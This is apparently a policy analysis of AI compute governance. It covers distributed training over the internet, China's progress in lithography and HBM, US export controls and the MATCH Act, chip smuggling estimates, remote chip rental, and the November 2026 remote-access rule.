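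INTELLECT-1 used few of the available techniques for limiting the time lost to communication. Its participants computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Epoch AI calculates that sending less data would in theory allow a run 64 times as large over the same connections, and that exchanging results while computing would allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

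Training over the internet also depends on people providing enough chips. The compute used in these runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen and uses two comparisons to estimate how far the networks could grow. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak speed, it could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines that maintain the Bitcoin currency are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI infers that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six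 years.

That looks generous. By Epoch AI's figures, Folding@home at its peak was less than three times as fast as Covenant AI's network. Bitcoin machines cannot train models, and their owners bought them to earn money, so they are evidence of what people will spend on a profitable activity, not of what they would lend to an AI project. The timing also seems off. Longer runs on larger networks would bring the total growth in compute to at most 5,000-fold, a limit they would reach in less than three years at twentyfold a year. By then, the leading runs, growing fivefold a year, would be well past 10^28 FLOP. So Epoch AI is probably right that these networks will not catch up this decade, and the gap will probably be wider than its comparisons suggest.

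Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid training over the internet for the same practical reason, since they can afford to build data centres that train models more efficiently.

### Does this undermine limits on large clusters?

Distributed training affects export controls less than it affects rules about large data centres. A country that cannot buy H100s gains little from a method for linking H100s over the internet, unless it already has a scattered stock of them or can use some abroad. Replacing AI chips with ordinary hardware requires splitting the model between gaming cards. Pluralis has done this with volunteers, but only for a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

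Distributed training is a more direct threat to a rule that limits or monitors clusters above a certain size. Barnett considers it one of the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on clusters too small for the rule to cover. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of an unmonitored cluster, which would make it harder to hold a large model, or by lowering the permitted size. Lower limits would mean inspecting many more owners. Barnett also suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of a training run, but concedes that a competent group might disguise them.

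Today's scattered runs are far too small to give anyone a leading model, but a fixed capability is easier to reach. Take the earlier example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, with the requirement falling threefold a year. Suppose a network starts at 6 × 10^23 FLOP and its compute grows twentyfold a year. The gap then shrinks 60-fold each year, so the network can train the capability after about 15 months, or 20 months if a scattered run needs six times as much compute as a central one. If the network grows only fivefold a year, the wait is between 23 and 31 months. The leaders would still be far ahead by then, but a rule that covered only large data centres would have missed the run.

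## Can chipmaking stay in a few hands?

The third premise of the argument for chip controls is that few can make AI chips. This is plainly true of the best chips in late 2026. They all depend on lithography machines from a single company, and three companies dominate the supply of the memory that sits beside the processor. But China already makes weaker AI chips, and it has been trying for over twenty years to make lithography machines. Forecasts of when it will succeed range from about 2030 to the 2040s, partly because forecasters define success differently.

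### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia, AMD and Google send their chip designs to a foundry, usually TSMC, which builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to print a pattern on the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern, deposit new material and inspect the result. A packaging plant then mounts the finished processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data.

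| Step | Who can do it at the leading edge | What slows newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and several others | Customers have written their software for existing chips |
| EUV lithography | ASML | The machine's complexity, and suppliers tied to ASML |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Skill that comes only from running advanced factories |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacking many memory chips without spoiling any |
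| Packaging | TSMC and a few others | Precision and capacity, though the equipment is less demanding |

Design has the most entrants of any stage of chipmaking. Chinese chip executives put the number of design firms in China at about 3,600 in an article summarised by the market research firm TrendForce, though most of these firms have nothing to do with AI.

EUV lithography is the hardest step to replace. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, one machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers. The machine turns tin droplets into a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light, then directs the light with mirrors that the German firm Carl Zeiss takes months to make and align. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes these optics works only for ASML, which owns almost a quarter of it. ASML bought its light-source supplier,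 Cymer, in 2013. A newcomer therefore can't simply order the most difficult parts from the companies that know how to make them.

Time is another barrier. The industry began commercial development of EUV in 1997, and TSMC started using it for 5 nm chips in 2020. (Names such as "5 nm" and "7 nm" refer to generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means smaller transistors.) Nikon and Canon, both experienced makers of lithography machines, never turned EUV into a product. ASML needed more than a decade of costly work to produce a commercial machine, and succeeded only because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it.

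A factory without EUV can use an older method, immersion lithography with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), in which a layer of water helps to focus the light. TrendForce reports that immersion DUV can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure. It can reach the 7 nm class if the factory exposes the same layer several times, but each exposure has to line up with the last, so more chips come out faulty. ASML dominates the market for immersion DUV machines too, with a 98.7% share in 2024, and Nikon has the rest.

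### Controls on the machines and the memory

The United States began restricting chipmaking equipment in October 2022, in the same rule that restricted AI chips, because a country that can buy the machines can eventually make the chips. It added more equipment in October 2023 and December 2024. The last of these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time.

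American firms make many of the etching, deposition and inspection machines, but no American firm makes advanced lithography machines, and two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean. The US government therefore needs other governments to act, or has to claim authority over foreign goods. It claims that authority through foreign direct product rules, which cover certain items made abroad with American technology, software or tools when they are going to particular places or buyers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes a provision of the December 2024 rule that could cover a tool made anywhere in the world if it contains a single American chip. The rule exempted partner countries such as Germany but applied to South Korea and Singapore unless they adopted similar controls.

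The Dutch government stopped the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under American pressure, and has required licences for some immersion DUV machines since 2023. American officials worried in June 2026 that an EUV machine might have reached China anyway, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*, but ASML denied shipping one.

These controls have had several gaps. The memory restrictions came late, and Rhodium Group notes that the press reported the plan six months before it took effect, which gave Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, plenty of time to stockpile Korean HBM. Other restrictions covered only particular Chinese companies, so other buyers in China could still get the same machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese companies were aggressively buying advanced DUV machines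 restricted in this way.

The largest gap is servicing. Chipmaking machines need constant calibration and new parts, and toolmakers station engineers in their customers' factories to provide both. The 2022 rule forced the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron had to withdraw only staff with American passports. The Dutch and Japanese governments later restricted spare parts and upgrades but refused to ban servicing. Dutch and Japanese companies argued that under a ban, Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would do the servicing instead, and foreign firms would no longer see how Chinese factories were using it.

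### The bill to make allies follow

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps by law. The bill has two main parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. One would ban the export of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. The other would presumptively deny equipment, spare parts and servicing to all sites of five companies: Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the US imposed its own on their companies. The Senate version allows up to 90 more days under certain conditions (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The bill had not become law by late November 2026, but its sponsors expected it to pass as part of the annual defence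 bill, and three committee chairmen wanted that bill to include three other export-control bills.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. Its trade minister said he would ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passed, and that the Netherlands and the EU would consider whether countermeasures were necessary. ASML has a lot to lose, because China accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025 and should account for about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief estimated a full servicing ban would cost it 14 to 15% of revenue.

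It isn't clear what a servicing ban would achieve. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of good chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who think the machines could stop working altogether within a year, but expresses doubt about this. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and Chinese factories could hire them directly. Getting parts would be harder. A DUV machine uses up its laser light source, and the usual replacements come from Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute. The bill's wording leaves open whether laser makers would have to stop deliveries, which may matter more to Chinese factories than losing ASML's engineers.

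### What China can make now

SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes this to DUV machines that China bought from ASML and stockpiled before the export restrictions, rather than to domestic equipment. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips.

SMIC has since gone a little further. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor and found that SMIC had made it with a newer process, N+3, again using DUV. But TechInsights does not expect the process to work for data-centre AI chips, because they are much larger and too many would be faulty. If faults fall at random on the wafer, the share of good chips, or yield, shrinks rapidly with size:

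yield of a chip n times as large = (yield of the small chip)^n

Suppose 80% of phone chips are good. An AI chip six times as large would then have a yield of 0.8^6, or about 26%. Manufacturers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, so the real loss is smaller. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that SMIC had doubled its yield on Huawei's Ascend AI chips from 20% to 40%. Rhodium Group cites this report but notes that its sources were anonymous.

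Low yields raise costs, but they may not be what limits China's output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's AI processors need at most 20,000 of these. The report concludes that China can make enough processors for a large domestic market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* gives more weight to SMIC's yields but also lists memory as a constraint.

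Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, if Huawei relies on Chinese supplies, and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte of memory, and this advantage grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total computing power:

2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220
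2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China is making progress in memory, but Nvidia's better processors cancel out much of it, and Huawei's output stays at about 1% of Nvidia's or less. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The consultancy Futurum Group is more favourable about Chinese memory. Its *Escape Velocity* says CXMT is shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, one generation behind SK Hynix. That doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, since a company can be one generation behind in design and still produce very little. Prices suggest memory is scarce. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*, which draws on Reuters, says Chinese chip designers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market at several times the usual price. Huawei raised the price of its upcoming Ascend 950DT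 by 20 to 50% in under two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The company says the Ascend 950 series will use its own HBM but has not said where or how it is made.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argues for keeping the controls, deliberately used optimistic figures: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, TrendForce reports, he found that Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His report also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 high-end chips for 2025. With the same mix of chips, Huawei would then have produced between 1 and 2% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

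Each chip is also weaker. McGuire notes that Huawei planned no chip faster than Nvidia's H200 before the Ascend 960, then due in late 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the first version up to the first quarter of 2027. Huawei also plans to link up to 100,000 Ascend chips in one cluster, and it is trying to get more out of older factories by rearranging circuits to shorten the paths between them. It hopes this will match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report, but independent evidence for this target is lacking. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argues that the number of chips Huawei can link matters little if it can't make many of them.

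That is true of a contest in total computing power, but it is less reassuring if the worry is a single model. Suppose Nvidia's output in a year equals ten million H100s. One per cent of that is 100,000, which could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about five months if the chips were all in one place and did nothing else, though by then the leaders would have moved on. Concentrating scarce chips on one project is clearly possible, since DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Chip scarcity will limit how many Chinese companies can train and serve large models long before it stops the country from producing one.

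### How soon could China replace ASML?

Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team completed it in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers, using parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had made no working chips. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

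Later news is consistent with a slow project. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described a prototype that had not made any chips. That autumn Landau Flint, a Chinese company founded in 2024, exhibited a light source for EUV machines. The company claims an output above 15 watts for one model, according to another Russian report, *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Commercial machines need hundreds of watts and must run reliably for long periods. The company's staff expected preparations for series production to take three to five years, and the light source is only one of the machine's main parts.

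China has made more progress with DUV. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. The company plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships about 130 a year. A Ukrainian summary of the story, bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, adds that some critical components still come from Japan and that delays at local suppliers are holding back production. The new machines are slower and less well made than ASML's, and a factory may need many months to approve one for regular use.

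AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses ASML's history to estimate when China will reach large-scale commercial production. It takes the number of years the industry or ASML needed to get there from a given stage and adds it to the year China reached that stage. SMEE, in the table below, is China's oldest lithography firm. Yuliangsheng is a newer firm with links to Huawei, and SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine since 2025.

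| Stage in China | Years needed abroad | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm: SMEE founded, 2002 | 30 | 2032 |
| DUV for 7 nm: SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 27 | 2038 |
| DUV for 7 nm: Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8 to 11 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm: a national plan sets the goal, 2015 | 23 | 2038 |
| EUV for 5 nm: Huawei takes a central role, 2021 | 23 | 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm: the Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 12 to 14 | 2037 to 2039 |

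The group treats the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV as starting points to be adjusted for China's circumstances. As a follower, China can skip dead ends such as the years ASML worked on xenon before it turned to tin. It can also steal designs, spend state money without waiting for a business case, and hire people who have built the machines. Hiring may be the most valuable of these, because it brings the practical skill that the Khan network's customers lacked. Members of the Shenzhen project said their prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff.

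Chinese suppliers, however, lack the decades of experience that Zeiss had. Domestic firms supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings for some DUV processes and have barely begun on those for EUV. Chinese foundries also have less to teach a toolmaker than TSMC had. The forecasts are based on one company's record, so they are less precise than they look. Still, followers do not always move faster. SMEE built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011 and has had negligible sales of it since.

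More optimistic forecasts often concern an easier goal. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, but thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The first Chinese machines will probably suit 28 nm chips, so UBS can be right about volume even if AI Futures Project is right that large-scale 7 nm production takes until the mid-2030s. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for thirteen years before anyone used EUV in commercial production.

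The investment research firm Bernstein expects Chinese firms to supply 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and to have more capacity than the market needs by 2028, according to the trade publication Forkast. The 55% figure is a share of sales inside China, which rises when Nvidia leaves even if Huawei makes no more chips than before. It counts Chinese firms' chips regardless of whose machines made them, so it is not evidence that China no longer needs ASML.

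### Do the controls speed up substitution?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warns that further restrictions could push China to develop its own machines sooner. ASML has an interest in saying this because it wants to keep its sales, but the argument is plausible. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, which funds the development of better chips. Similarly, a factory that can't buy foreign machines has to let domestic toolmakers test theirs on real production lines, giving them the experience they need to improve.

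There is some evidence for both steps. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory, but in 2025 SMIC was testing one.

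Defenders of the controls answer that China wanted independence long before 2022. SMEE was founded in 2002, the state renewed its lithography programme in 2008, and a national plan made EUV a goal in 2015. They argue that without a ban, China would have built a large chip industry with imported machines while still developing its own, so a ban takes away the imports and adds little to its motivation. Rhodium Group observed in early 2025 that American policymakers had come to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of the controls.

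The controls probably sped up the development of Chinese chipmaking machines, although China's ambition to build them came first. For twenty years that ambition produced very little in lithography, because factories could buy from ASML and preferred to. Huawei moved into chipmaking equipment after losing access to TSMC in 2020, and the most promising Chinese toolmakers date from 2021 and 2022.

Even if export controls speed up China's development of chipmaking machines, they leave it with fewer chips until domestic machines replace the imports it would otherwise have had. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. Its own industry hopes to make 20 in 2027, and they will be worse. If AI Futures Project is roughly right, replacing the lost imports will take until the 2030s. After that, China might be better supplied than it would have been without the controls,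 and no longer vulnerable to foreign pressure. That trade is more acceptable to someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive than to someone who expects a long competition.

The argument about demand is also stronger against controls on chips than against controls on equipment. An Nvidia chip sold to China may take an order from Huawei, while a lithography machine helps Huawei fill its orders. If Washington's aim is to keep China dependent, it makes sense to license some Nvidia sales to China while telling the Dutch to sell fewer machines, though European critics call this inconsistent. But Huawei can't currently make enough chips to meet demand, as its price rises suggest. Until Chinese production catches up, Nvidia's sales would mostly reduce Huawei's prices, not the number of chips it sells.

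Nobody seems to have measured how much the controls have accelerated substitution. Some observations would help to settle it:

- **Chinese toolmakers' market share, by type of machine.** If controls drive substitution, the share should rise faster for a type of machine after it comes under control than for types still freely on sale. Officials tend to restrict the machines that China finds hardest to make, so the comparison has to be between rates of change, not levels.
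- **Huawei's orders and research spending when Nvidia can sell more in China.** These should fall if the demand argument is right, and barely change if state policy pays for the effort regardless.
- **SMIC's yields after a servicing ban, if Congress passes one.** A steep decline over 12 to 18 months would show that China still depends on foreign support, while stable yields would support the companies that said Chinese engineers could take over.
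- **The number of production wafers that Chinese lithography machines print.** AI Futures Project considers this a much better sign of progress than any announcement of a new machine. It would also help to date the end of the third premise, because a control on ASML's machines loses its force once Chinese factories can expand without them.

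## Can chips and access to them be withheld?

The United States has kept a lot of computing power from China, but much less than the wording of its rules suggests. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China rents almost a quarter of its AI compute abroad and gets about another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The United States still has roughly 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, according to ServerNews' summary of the institute's work, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

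The fourth premise of the argument for chip controls is that the makers and their governments can withhold the chips and their use. This is partly true. The US government has been fairly good at stopping open sales but poor at stopping smuggling. It hardly tried to stop chips from being rented until November 2026, and it has repeatedly changed its policy on what to withhold.

### Four years of changing rules

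The first controls, in October 2022, required exporters to get a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China, and officials would normally refuse one. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, changed how it rated chips and extended the rules to more countries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists more than forty countries for which exporters then needed a licence, including Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Officials would normally approve sales to those not under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so that they couldn't buy through foreign subsidiaries. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not on the list, so companies there could still buy the best chips without a licence unless they were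 headquartered in China.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend chip export controls to the rest of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China stayed cut off, and most others could import chips only up to a cap. Small orders needed no licence if they totalled no more than 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance, the official rating of a chip's speed) per customer per year. The White House estimated this limit at roughly 1,700 advanced chips (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it took eighteen months to issue a replacement.

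US policy on sales to China itself also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted the restriction in July, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that China then restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reported.

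A January 2026 rule put this into effect by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American buyers short, and the chips had to be independently tested in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds that exporters had to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries of concern. The next day Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imported AI chips that were not for the American technology supply chain. Since chips bound for China had to enter the United States for testing, the tariff is probably how the government meant to collect its share.

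### Smuggled chips

There is no record of smuggled chips, so every total must be inferred from known cases. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is only about 3% of the world's stock, but about as much as xAI had at the time and roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

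Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. The first used indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second used journalists' reports from China, where selling the chips is legal, on how many vendors there were and how much each sold. The central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both have wide ranges.

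The first estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling comes to light:

chips smuggled = chips known to have been smuggled / share of smuggling detected

If the known cases did bring in the equivalent of 150,000 H100s and investigators detect 25% of smuggling, the total is 600,000. It would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI uses 25% as its central value, partly because of evidence on tax evasion, but says the available evidence isn't enough to determine the true rate.

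Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst later estimated a cumulative total equivalent to 452,000 H100s. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI adapted the think tank's method for its second estimate.

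Two cases make up about nine tenths of the alleged diversion, by volume, in the reports Epoch AI collected. In the larger one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent it on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, though the prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the total arrived. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the rest went, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

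If most smuggling goes through a few large schemes, the authorities can reduce it a lot by closing one. But large schemes are the easiest to notice, so the true share of small ones may be higher than the known cases suggest.

How the chips are distributed in China also matters. Vendors told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000, all far too small for training a leading model. xAI's equally large stock was far more useful for that because xAI could use many of its chips together. The biggest smuggling schemes may have supplied larger clusters, but there is little public evidence about where their servers ended up.

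### The Megaspeed case

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department that ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

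BIS could have put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, at any time, but waited until 23 November 2026. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, an accusation that Beijing calls groundless. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. BIS also listed six other companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that one was a unit of Alibaba, which denied diverting restricted chips.

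The delay was probably at least partly political. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, ETV Bharat reports. BIS had added no new names to its list since October 2025.

Officials and critics then disagreed about what the listing does. Chris McGuire, a former government official, pointed out that BIS had left off a footnote that extends such bans to goods made abroad with American technology. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan, he argued, the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to get them. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports BIS's reply that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever it was made. BIS seems to be right about the best chips, because Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*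 explains that a separate worldwide rule already covers them. The missing footnote should therefore matter only for slower chips.

### Chips for rent

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships none of these to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese firm that was not allowed to import H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell.

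Estimates of how much of China's compute is rented remotely are rough. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access will give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million, and forecasts 2.8 million out of 8.8 million for the end of 2027. That puts the rented share at 22% in 2026 and 32% in 2027, which Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* rounds to a quarter and a third. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at a fifth as of November 2026, close to the Institute's 22%, but its figures imply a total of almost 6 million. ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third in April, and lowered the figure after building a new model.

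Rented chips matter more for training leading models than their overall share suggests, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents a third of the compute it could use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Anthropic was using roughly that much at the end of 2025. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group show signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. Even if he is right, the companies may have used smuggled chips rather than rented ones.

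Renting is probably easier for Washington to stop than smuggling. A smuggled server is hard to find and almost impossible to get back. Rented chips sit in large buildings that outsiders can identify, and their owners depend on American suppliers for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI tracks the foreign data centres whose tenants are probably Chinese, and ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch's data that 94% of their compute is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In early November 2026, before any new rule, the American company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

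### Licences for almost 900,000 chips

Buyers can get around a control by smuggling or renting chips, but the US government can also permit the sale. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Chinese companies sought 3.4 million advanced AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The article draws on data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November.

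Most of these were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The H200 is officially rated as fast as the H100, and the MI325X about a third faster. If the companies had received everything, they would have gained at least the equivalent of 879,000 H100s. That exceeds Epoch AI's central estimate for all the smuggling up to the end of 2025.

But very few of the chips arrived. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported that by May about ten companies had permission to buy them, but none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee on 14 July that there had been "very few shipments", and Forkast also quotes him as describing "a very small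 quantity of chips". The committee's documents mark several of the largest orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Deliveries of H200s to China have been low in 2026 largely because China itself has in effect blocked imports to make its companies use domestic chips. The low deliveries therefore show that a buyer's government can refuse chips, but they are poor evidence that the United States can withhold them. The Chinese government could quickly change its mind, and Hindustan Times mentions reports of a large stockpile in Hong Kong that the government could let in.

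McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Commerce Department responded that the January rule had added significant security requirements. The Pentagon's list includes Tencent, which runs China's main messaging app, and the carmaker BYD, so the percentage partly reflects how broad the list is. Still, chips licensed for Tencent's civilian business could also be used for military work.

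BIS was much stricter about some data centres outside China. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own facilities in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's rented compute, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

### What the November 2026 rule does

BIS posted the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when published three days later. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and created two main controls in its place.

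A rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in these countries without a licence if the seller reports the shipments every month (National Law Review, 2026). The rule also sets licence terms for the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

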